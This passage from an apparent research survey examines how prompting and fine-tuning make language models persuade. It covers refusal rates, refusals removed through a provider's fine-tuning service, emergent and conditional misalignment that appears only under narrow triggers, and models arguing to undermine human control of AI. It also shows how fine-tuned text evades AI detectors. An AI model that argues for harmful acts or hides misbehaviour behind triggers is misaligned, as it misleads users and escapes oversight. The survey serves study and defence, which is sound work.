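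Here fine-tuning did make a difference, especially on topics where the standard model had refused most often. On harmless topics, both versions almost always tried to persuade, so fine-tuning had little room to increase attempts. The conspiracy experiments were similar to the harmless topics in this respect, because in 2025 GPT-4o also attempted persuasion on nearly all conspiracy theories.

### Refusal rates in newer models

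FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that attempts fell sharply in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro after it had disclosed its results to the three developers. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published a retest with newer models. These are the attempt rates on the clearly harmful topics:

| Model | Attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | near 0% |
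| Claude Opus 4.5 | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | about 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | about 90% |

The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a request before answering, made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro and none for the other two models. Changing the prompt mattered less. When the researchers removed the sentence about a research study and the one about persuading "as if your life depends on it", Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75 percent of the topics. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, tried less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although in the previous generation the smaller model had tried more often.

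A model can have a rate near zero on 100 topics and still comply occasionally. If it argued for a harmful act in response to 1 percent of requests, it would have a 37 percent chance of making no attempts in a single run of all 100.

On conspiracy theories, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15 to 20 percent of the time, while earlier models almost never refused. But in the revised conspiracy paper, GPT-5.2 refused nearly every time. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The prompts also differed, and the conspiracy paper's prompt explicitly allowed lying, which may have made a newer model more likely to refuse.

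All of these models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Gemini's rates rose and fell so much from one release to the next that they are a poor guide to how newer versions behave.

### When a prompt is not enough

Persuasion experiments often ignore a model's refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) adapted the methods of seven academic studies, five of which didn't mention refusals. It first scores each refusal as zero persuasion, to measure the model as people encounter it, and then excludes refusals, to measure how persuasive the model is when it complies. The two results can differ widely for a model that refuses often.

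Zero may even be too generous, as the conversations in which GPT-4o ended up debunking the theory show. Suppose a model argues for a conspiracy theory in only 5 percent of conversations, moving people 12 points when it does. If the refusals change nothing, the average effect is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points. If the model instead argues against the theory and lowers belief by 14.4 points, as in the accuracy experiment, the average is

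0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × (−14.4) ≈ −13 points

so the operator would on average produce the opposite of what they wanted. Fine-tuning that raised compliance to 98 percent would bring the average to about +11 points, even if it made the arguments no better. In a case like this, almost the whole difference between prompting and fine-tuning comes from a, the share of conversations in which the model complies.

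A model's refusal makes prompting insufficient only for someone who has to use that model. In a small student project from early 2026, Begmuratov ran FAR.AI's test on four open-weight models with 100 conspiracy theories. The models tried to persuade in 85 to 100 percent of cases, so it was easy to find one that would argue for conspiracy theories without fine-tuning. Safeguards in the small models were also weaker in Uzbek, so a refusal rate measured in English may not hold in languages with less training data.

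Fewer models would argue for the most extreme positions, though Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model, did. Nobody knows how many people such arguments would persuade, because testing them on human participants would be unethical. The shifts of 12 to 14 points were measured in people who were already unsure about a conspiracy theory, and someone firmly opposed to violence would probably be much harder to persuade.

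## What fine-tuning does to a model that nobody asks to persuade

In the conspiracy experiments, someone had told the model which side to argue for. Most chatbot users give no such instruction. A persuasion prompt in somebody else's conversation can't affect them, but fine-tuning can, because every later conversation uses the changed weights. If a company trains a model to sell insurance and also uses it to answer general questions, the model might start arguing with people who only wanted information.

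The four-cell comparison misses this risk, because both of its columns contain an instruction to persuade. Measuring it takes a third column without one.

### How long each method lasts

A prompt's effect can weaken during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the system prompt makes up less and less of the text the model is processing. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told three models to be cold or sarcastic and sent them the same scripts of 100 user messages. The models drifted back toward their default style even though the system prompt stayed in place.

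The effect of persuasion prompts also seems to fade during a conversation. When Kowal and colleagues extended their test to ten turns, the model tried to persuade less often as the conversations went off topic or it started flattering the user. The British political conversations averaged only seven turns, so fading probably matters more for chatbots that people talk to for hours.

Fine-tuning is harder to override than a system prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used each method to give three open models personalities such as sarcastic, poetic or malicious. When told to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the fine-tuned ones kept their personality best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the fine-tuned model wrote the second. The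 second reply usually showed the personality, although nothing earlier in the conversation suggested it. The study did not test persuasion strategies, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning changes the weights used in every later conversation, but the changed behavior may appear in only some of them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were harmful or otherwise seriously inappropriate, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A model fine-tuned to persuade could likewise behave normally until a conversation resembles its training data, though nobody seems to have tested this.

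### Harmless arguments as training data

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on arguments from Anthropic's public dataset. To train only on truthful persuasion, they removed the 280 arguments that Anthropic had produced with its deceptive prompt. This left 1,014 arguments on uncontroversial subjects, though these could still contain honest mistakes. Each training example had a claim as the user's message and an argument for it as the reply.

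They then ran FAR.AI's test of persuasion attempts, keeping its skeptical simulated user and model judge but removing the instruction to persuade. The table shows the percentage of first replies that argued for the claim. The intervals are calculated from these percentages, assuming one reply for each of the 100 claims in a category.

| Kind of claim | Before training | After training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
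|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | +36 (23 to 49) |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% | +13 (0 to 26) |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | +8 (−5 to 21) |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | +4 (0 to 10) |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% | −1 (−13 to 11) |

The increase for conspiracy theories is far too large to be due to chance. The other increases are less certain, including the one for clearly harmful acts, which is based on four replies. In one case, the user condemned kidnapping and torturing someone's relative, and the fine-tuned model answered that such measures may sometimes be necessary to protect others. The unmodified model had agreed with the user.

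The training data contained no conspiracy theories, so the model must have picked up something more general. It may just have learned to argue for whatever claim comes up, since every training example did that. The sample replies fit this explanation. When a user doubted that fresh juice tastes better than bottled juice, the unmodified model discussed the advantages of both, while the fine-tuned one called fresh juice "simply unparalleled". A model with this habit could argue for a conspiracy theory just because a user mentioned it, without any harmful aim.

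### What the attempt rates leave out

The unmodified model's rates of attempted persuasion are surprisingly high, given that nobody asked it to persuade. This is partly because ordinary models give reasons and evidence unasked, and correcting someone who doubts a true fact counts as an attempt. The rate for harmless facts was 91 percent before training and rose further with training. But the judge also found attempts in 78 percent of the unmodified model's replies on controversial issues, although Chang and colleagues describe these replies as typically balanced. The judge may have counted any reply that mentioned a good argument for the claim.

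Human labelers had checked the judge only on conversations in which the model was told to persuade. Even in those, it agreed with them on clearly harmful topics just 77 percent of the time. That agreement is high enough to detect a rise from 23 to 59 percent, but too low to be sure of a rise from 0 to 4 percent.

The test also counts only arguments for the claim. If the fine-tuned model argued against a conspiracy theory, the judge recorded no attempt. The model could therefore have argued more often about controversial issues, counting both sides, even though the result for those issues was flat.

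Chang and colleagues trained one small model once, on one dataset. They counted how often it tried to persuade simulated users, so we don't know whether it would change anyone's mind. They also had no control model fine-tuned on neutral essays, so it is unclear how much of the increase in attempts comes from learning to persuade and how much from any fine-tuning that replaces balanced answers with essays.

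### A malicious persona, and steering without training

Training on malicious replies had much larger effects. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on ordinary questions paired with stereotypically evil answers, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for an earlier experiment. Persuasion attempts rose from 23 to 70 percent for conspiracy theories, from 25 to 59 percent for undermining human control, and from 0 to 82 percent for clearly harmful acts. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

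Attempts to persuade users of harmless facts fell from 91 to 6 percent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to make users believe falsehoods. But the simulated user already doubted the fact, so a model that agreed with the user, or merely insulted them, would have produced the same drop.

They also tried to bring out persuasion without any training, by steering the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers first find a direction v that separates the activations of a model showing some trait from those of a model that doesn't. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it:

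new activation = old activation + c × v

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the addition stops. Steering toward an evil, flattering or fabricating personality changed the model's character as intended, but had small and inconsistent effects on persuasion. For example, steering toward fabrication raised the rate of persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 24 to 28 percent, but slightly lowered it in most other categories. Even a direction built from examples of persuasion attempts in the original test made little difference, and no steered model argued for a clearly harmful act.

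In Chang and colleagues' experiments, unprompted persuasion emerged only when they changed the weights. But they tried only a few steering strengths, and they didn't test a system prompt that gives the model an evil personality without mentioning persuasion. Such a prompt might have similar side effects, though they would disappear when the prompt was removed. Giving Llama 3 the role of a tabloid journalist made its paraphrases more persuasive, even though nobody asked it to persuade.

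Telling a model to behave well may not undo what it learned in training. El and Zou gave their models persuasive tasks and told them to stay truthful, yet nine of ten measures of harmful content rose after they trained the models to win over simulated audiences. The share of campaign statements containing disinformation, for example, rose from 5.7 to 7.2 percent for Qwen3 8B and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

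### Training a model not to write propaganda

The same persistence can be useful when the training discourages manipulation. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) first prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3 to write propaganda in the form of a news article with an extreme viewpoint, an urgent tone and only supporting facts. The topics came from real news stories, such as Saudi oil exports and the Brexit negotiations.

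They trained one classifier to tell propaganda from ordinary news and others to find specific techniques in each sentence:

- *Name-calling*: labeling someone or something in a way that the audience fears, hates or admires.
- *Loaded language*: words with strong emotional implications.
- *Appeal to fear*: presenting the alternative as frightening.
- *Flag-waving*: appealing to national or group feeling.
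- *Exaggeration or minimization*: making something seem much bigger or smaller than it is.

Jose and colleagues left a sixth classifier, for casting doubt on someone's credibility, out of their main results because it agreed so poorly with human experts. The propaganda classifier was much more reliable and matched the experts' labels on at least 93 percent of the Llama articles they checked. The technique classifiers made more mistakes, such as labeling a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving.

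The propaganda classifier identified 99 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral as propaganda, and 77 percent of those by Llama. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the human writers.

Jose and colleagues then tried to stop this with a system prompt that described the model as a factual assistant and forbade propaganda. It made no difference for GPT-4o, and the classifier still labeled 99 percent of its articles as propaganda. In the conspiracy experiments, a system prompt telling GPT-4o to make only accurate claims had worked better, weakening its case for the theories. No user was asking the model to lie in those experiments, whereas here the user's request directly contradicted the system prompt, and GPT-4o followed the user.

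The next step was to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of articles about the same subject, one neutral and one propagandistic. Supervised fine-tuning used only the neutral articles, while direct preference optimization used both. The third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines imitation and comparison in one step:

loss = −log p(better) − λ × log σ( log [ odds(better) / odds(worse) ] ), where odds = p / (1 − p)

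The first term rewards the model for imitating the neutral article. The second rewards it for making that article more likely than the propaganda, and λ sets the weight of this second term. In both terms, p is an average over the words of the article. Unlike direct preference optimization, ORPO doesn't need the model's original probabilities for comparison.

Jose and colleagues asked each version for propaganda on 250 new subjects:

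| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 77% | 24.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

ORPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in the first column could be due to chance, but the ORPO model also used significantly fewer techniques. Two experts read 50 of its articles without knowing the classifier's labels and together identified one as propaganda.

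When Jose and colleagues prompted the unmodified Llama for neutral articles, the classifier labeled 14.4 percent of them propaganda. The ORPO model's rate of 10 percent is therefore about as low as anyone could expect, which suggests that the model largely did not follow the request and wrote ordinary news.

The comparison with the system prompt is imperfect because the published figure for the prompt is for GPT-4o, while all the fine-tuning was on Llama. Jose and colleagues tried only one wording of the ban and didn't check whether the fine-tuned models could still write a legitimate campaign speech or opinion piece.

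No readers saw the articles, so a drop in techniques doesn't show that the articles became less persuasive. In the British experiments, the most persuasive prompt was an instruction to use evidence and avoid emotional appeals. The technique classifiers wouldn't flag a calm article full of selected facts, but it might change more minds than one full of flag-waving.

### When a lasting change is a danger or a protection

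A safeguard trained into the weights persists, which helps mainly against users who can only write prompts. They can't delete it, whereas a ban in the system prompt may not survive a direct request. The trained safeguard offers much less protection against someone who can fine-tune the model again. Kowal and colleagues removed most of GPT-4o's refusals by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own training service.

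The persistence of fine-tuning is dangerous when the training goes wrong, because the change reaches people who never chose it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Its test results had looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery. Two days after the release was complete, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. To remove the cause, it had to go back to the earlier model, which took about another 24 hours.

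OpenAI could do this because it controlled the model ChatGPT was running. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Further training does not reliably fix the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which made it misbehave broadly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation, after which it passed the standard tests almost perfectly. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, bad answers were about ten times as common, though still rare at 0.41 percent.

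For a single persuasive task, such as a vaccination campaign, prompting is therefore safer than fine-tuning, and the evidence from Britain suggests it needn't be less effective. An organization that fine-tunes a model anyway should use it only for that task, or first test how it answers people who haven't asked to be persuaded.

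## Telling prompted and fine-tuned text from human writing

Someone who reads a persuasive post online usually sees only the text, not the prompt or training behind it. They may want to know whether a machine wrote it and whether it uses persuasive techniques. These are separate questions, because a chatbot can write a recipe that isn't meant to persuade anyone, and politicians have long used fear and flattery on voters.

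### Tweets by prompted and fine-tuned models

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning directly. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on 11 divisive topics, such as abortion and Brexit. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models then wrote tweets on the same topics. Some prompts asked for a paraphrase of a human tweet, some asked for ten variations on one, and others gave only a topic and a stance.

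The researchers also fine-tuned each model on unrelated tweets from 2019 and gave it the topic-and-stance prompt. This compares each model with and without fine-tuning under the same prompt, although the training taught it to sound like a Twitter user, not to persuade.

Their most accurate detector was RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained separately on tweets from each generator. They also used GPTZero, a commercial detector, without modifying it. The table shows each detector's accuracy on tweets written from a topic and a stance. Half of the test tweets were written by people, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

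| Model that wrote the tweets | RoBERTa, before fine-tuning | RoBERTa, after | GPTZero, before fine-tuning | GPTZero, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o lowered RoBERTa's accuracy at telling the model's text from human writing by 28 percentage points. The choice of prompt mattered less. RoBERTa was still 87 to 94 percent accurate on text from the unmodified GPT-4o when the prompt contained a human tweet.

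GPTZero's results are worse than they may look. On a test that is half human,

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

so an accuracy of 50 percent means that it flagged human tweets as often as fine-tuned ones. A flag would then contain no information about who wrote the tweet.

RoBERTa's 71.6 percent is also optimistic, because a platform would rarely have training examples from the model it was trying to detect. A RoBERTa trained on the unmodified GPT-4o's tweets was only 50.5 percent accurate on the fine-tuned version. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that even examples from a closely related fine-tuned model are a poor substitute, but for GPT-4o they gave 69.4 percent accuracy, against 71.9 percent in the same test for examples from the model itself. The related model was fine-tuned on the same collection of tweets, which an investigator probably wouldn't have.

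People were bad at telling tweets by either version of GPT-4o from human ones, even when they knew to look for AI text, as the ChangeMyView users did not. In a test, 250 online participants classified 61.2 percent of tweets correctly when the AI tweets came from the unmodified model and 53.9 percent when they came from the fine-tuned one, a statistically significant difference. The gap between people and software is more striking, since RoBERTa almost never missed tweets from the unmodified model.

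Tweets are harder to classify because they are short, but fine-tuning also makes longer text harder to detect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models imitate famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged as AI-written 97 percent of the excerpts from prompted models, 3 percent of those from versions of ChatGPT fine-tuned on an author's complete works, and none of those by human writers.

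### Why the training examples matter

A prompt can describe a style, but the model fills in everything the prompt leaves out from its own habits. Asked for a casual tweet, the unmodified GPT-4o wrote a chatbot's idea of one. Dawkins and colleagues measured the difference from human tweets on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference and positive values mean that the model's tweets had more of a feature:

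| Feature | Unmodified GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |

A model fine-tuned on people's tweets learns how often they make typos, share links or leave a thought unfinished, which few people would think to put in a prompt. Detectors rely on many such small differences, and training on a community's own writing shrinks most of them at once. Some differences remain. For example, GPT-4o used too many hashtags before fine-tuning and too few afterward.

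By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on a chatbot's writing should leave a model sounding like a chatbot. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. When leading models were asked to name the company behind a text, the three most accurate attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output.

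The small Llama model in the conspiracy-page experiment learned to persuade from Anthropic's dataset, much of which Claude had written, so its text may be fairly easy to recognize as machine-written. The fine-tuned GPT-4o on ChangeMyView learned from Reddit users, so its text may be much harder to recognize. Nobody seems to have run a detector on either model's text.

### Detectors in 2026

Commercial detectors now catch nearly all English prose from models given plain prompts and rarely flag human prose. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were blog posts, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors, almost certainly written before ChatGPT was released. The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

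| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, basic prompt | AI passages missed, prompt to imitate an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

A prompt can therefore make text harder to detect, especially in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations. But the detectors still caught 82 to 90 percent overall, whereas Pangram had caught only 3 percent of Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned excerpts. These results are only roughly comparable, because that experiment used older models and an older version of Pangram. Epoch AI didn't test text from fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much better the newer detectors would do on it.

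Pangram 4 followed in July. In the company's own tests, it detected 99.66 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.0041 percent of human text, according to The Decoder (2026). In an independent test, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period with little or no AI writing. The detector flagged two, a similarly low rate of about 0.01 percent.

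Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram Labs, tested version 4.1 on a large collection of public datasets. It caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. With a sample that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with a plain prompt and no special training, also caught 97 percent and flagged one human text. In 2024, GPT-4o was right only 55 percent of the time on a smaller sample of the same material.

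These rates don't carry over to every kind of text. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 labeled at most a quarter of the mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed. It caught 71 percent of the non-English texts in the web study. In *Pangram 3.3*, the company's description of an earlier version, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report false-positive rates of 0.49 percent for poetry and 0.02 percent for English academic writing. They recommend the detector for longer texts in complete sentences, which excludes many tweets and chat messages.

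Detectors also differ a lot in quality. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of research at the University of Chicago, open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that even strong trained detectors can be highly confident that human text is machine-written when the text comes from a field missing from their training data.

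Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI lightly edit scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which the detectors had flagged. Pangram then flagged 64 percent of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 percent. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the reader wants to know, since AI changed the wording but a person made the argument. A flag on a campaign letter may likewise mean only that a volunteer asked a chatbot to fix the grammar.

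*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as AI. Their false-positive rates were much higher when the label "mixed" also counted as AI use.

### When most of the texts are human

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations if machine-written text is rare. Let b be the share of texts that a machine wrote, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

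share of flags that are correct = b × d / ( b × d + (1 − b) × f )

Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments and machines wrote 1,000 of them, so b is 1 percent. A detector with a detection rate of 97 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent flags 970 machine comments and about 10 human ones:

0.01 × 0.97 / ( 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ) = 0.99

The table adds a detector with a false-positive rate of 4 percent, like Originality.ai's in Epoch AI's test. It also adds a case where a fine-tuned model writes all the machine comments and the detector catches 3 percent of them, as Pangram did with the literary excerpts.

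| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Machine comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 10 | 99% |
| 97% | 4% | 970 | 3,960 | 20% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 30 | 10 | 75% |

At the 4 percent rate, four out of five accusations would be wrong, even though the detector catches nearly every machine comment. If machine comments were rarer, say only 10 of the 100,000, even the better detector would flag about as many people as machines.

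When the machine-written comments come from a fine-tuned model, most flags are correct, but the detector misses 970 of those comments. The chance that an unflagged comment is machine-written is 970 / (970 + 98,990), or 0.97 percent, barely lower than the 1 percent before running the detector. Passing a detector is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote something if the author could have used a fine-tuned model. If all the machine-written comments came from prompted models instead, the chance would fall to 0.03 percent with the same detector.

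The detection rates in this example come from passages mostly longer than a forum comment, so detection would probably be worse on a real forum.

### How software labels persuasive techniques

Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, trained a classifier to recognize four strategies:

- *Causal*: the argument points to the consequences of an action.
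- *Empirical*: it offers statistics, examples or sources.
- *Emotional*: it uses language meant to stir up feelings such as fear or hope.
- *Moral*: it appeals to right and wrong, duty or justice.

The researchers had models debate 146 controversial topics, with instructions to use or avoid a particular strategy. Five copies of GPT-4o, each playing a person with a different background, then rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each argument used each strategy, so one argument could score high on several. The researchers averaged these ratings, rescaled them to 0–1, and trained RoBERTa to predict them from the text.

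The classifier's scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with GPT-4o's ratings of new arguments, but only at 0.61 to 0.73 with people's average ratings. For US presidential debates, the correlations with human ratings were 0.57 to 0.62. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as, say, an emotional argument. Even with a yes-or-no choice, average agreement between two raters was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. The score for a single text is therefore rough, though averages over thousands of texts can still show a trend.

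Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, use word lists and fixed rules instead of a trained classifier. Their program measures 55 features, such as statistics, hedges and urgent language, and groups them into 15 dimensions. For many features, the score is

score = 1 − e^(−0.5 × r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. Two matches give a score of 0.63, and further matches add less and less. Anyone can see which words produced a score, but the rules miss irony and implied meaning. They also count an invented statistic as evidence, so they can't separate a well-sourced argument from one full of fabrications.

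In 86 percent of 289 comparisons, people agreed with the program about which of two texts showed more of the feature. The test was fairly easy because each comparison paired a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one.

Neither tool measures attitude change, and the features predict it poorly. Gong and colleagues used these features to predict which ChangeMyView replies had earned a delta, and were right 58.5 percent of the time. Always predicting a delta would have been right about 52 percent of the time, judging by the published error rates. On Anthropic's dataset, they predicted which arguments had moved a reader by more than one point and were right 53 percent of the time, while always predicting "no" would have been right about 67 percent.

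### Why a label doesn't reveal the source

A strategy label helps identify the source of a text only if some sources use the strategy more often than others. Suppose the label "empirical" applies to 60 percent of arguments by prompted models, 60 percent of those by fine-tuned models and 40 percent of those by people. If a text has the label, the odds that a machine wrote it rise by a factor of 60 / 40 = 1.5. On the forum where machines wrote 1 percent of the comments, that raises the chance from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. The label doesn't change the odds that the text came from a prompted model rather than a fine-tuned one, because 60 / 60 = 1.

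Real rates would differ, but they also depend on the particular prompt or training data. In Britain, the information prompt filled conversations with evidence, but the deep canvassing prompt did not. A policy analyst or a model fine-tuned on evidence-heavy arguments could write much like a model given the information prompt.

AI detectors can provide a little evidence of whether a machine-written text came from a prompted or a fine-tuned model. If a set of machine-written excerpts were split evenly between the two, and the detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, 97 of every 100 flagged excerpts would come from prompted models. This would not work for models fine-tuned on a chatbot's writing, and an unflagged text could still have been written by a person.

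General-purpose models can sometimes identify the company whose model wrote a text, too. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But it identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the test didn't cover whether the model had been fine-tuned or what the prompt said. An investigator would usually need the provider's records or the model itself to find out either.

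## What providers, evaluators and regulators can see

Where a model runs determines who can see its prompt, training data and weights.

### Three places to run a model

With a hosted model such as ChatGPT, every prompt and reply passes through the provider's servers. If a customer uses the provider's fine-tuning service, the provider also receives the training examples and stores the altered weights. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them on their own computer can keep all of this private. In this table, the operator is whoever sets the model up to persuade, and the user is the person who talks with it.

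| Who can see it | Hosted model | Provider's fine-tuning service | Open weights run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Operator, provider | Operator, provider | Operator |
| Training data | None exists | Operator, provider | Operator |
| Altered model | None exists | Provider has the weights; operator can only use the model | Operator |
| Conversations | User, operator, provider | User, operator, provider | User, operator |

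Providers may not check everything they are able to see, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. A provider with access to the training data can still fail to stop harmful training. Kowal and colleagues, for example, removed most of GPT-4o's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

Many operators have a chatbot write posts and then publish them on a social network. The chatbot's provider and the network both have the text, but the provider lacks the readers' reactions and the network lacks the prompt, so an investigator has to match their records.

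### What the weights reveal

Anyone with both versions of a model can detect fine-tuning by subtracting one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

If every difference is zero, the copy has the same weights as the original. LoRA leaves a more specific trace, because it builds the change to each table of weights by multiplying two much thinner tables:

ΔW = s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmless arguments, they made the thin tables 32 numbers wide. Some of that model's tables have 3,584 rows and columns, and this training changes every row by a mixture of the same 32 patterns. Ordinary training of all the weights would be very unlikely to produce such a simple change.

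Comparing a model's weights with the original weights can show that they changed, but not what the model learned. Compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer also changes its weights. Someone still has to test the model to find out whether the training made it more persuasive. The comparison also requires the original weights, which only the provider has if the model is closed.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Police who seized a computer running an unmodified Llama model could check every weight and find no trace of the prompt, although they might find the system prompt in another file. The same check would miss re-ranking, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

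### Influence operations that used ChatGPT

In a covert influence operation, people hide who they are to sway public opinion. OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for this and publishes reports about them. It looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges, according to the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The June 2025 edition covers ten cases of misuse, including influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran.

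In 2026, OpenAI described four influence operations in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. The operators prompted ChatGPT in all seven, and OpenAI doesn't mention fine-tuning in any of them. OpenAI rates reach from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. Category 1 means the activity stayed on one platform, and category 4 means it reached mainstream media.

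| Operation | Signals | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | "Argentine" news pages on Facebook with managers in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | Low category 4; articles on regional news sites, but almost no reaction to Facebook posts |
| Criticizing the US and its allies in Africa | A tip from Meta; instructions in Russian from a manager; an expert author who apparently doesn't exist | Low category 4; articles on African news sites |
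| Content for the Russian network Rybar | Generated comments that exactly matched posts by seemingly unrelated accounts | High category 3; the main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to edit | No rating; most of the posts found had no real audience |
| Blaming US data centers for electricity prices | Prompts in Chinese for posts by "Americans"; uploaded work reports | Category 1 |
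| Criticizing US tariffs and technology policy | Prompts in Chinese; a user who called the accounts a "water army" | Category 1 |
| Promoting a supposed research institute in Israel | Prompts in Russian to hide any sign that the writer was Russian | Low category 3; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |

Operators often revealed themselves by using ChatGPT for administrative work. In the Argentine case, one asked it for help with instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day. The operators behind the data center campaign had ChatGPT polish reports on how to avoid detection by Facebook. OpenAI would not have seen any of this if the operators had run a model on their own computers.

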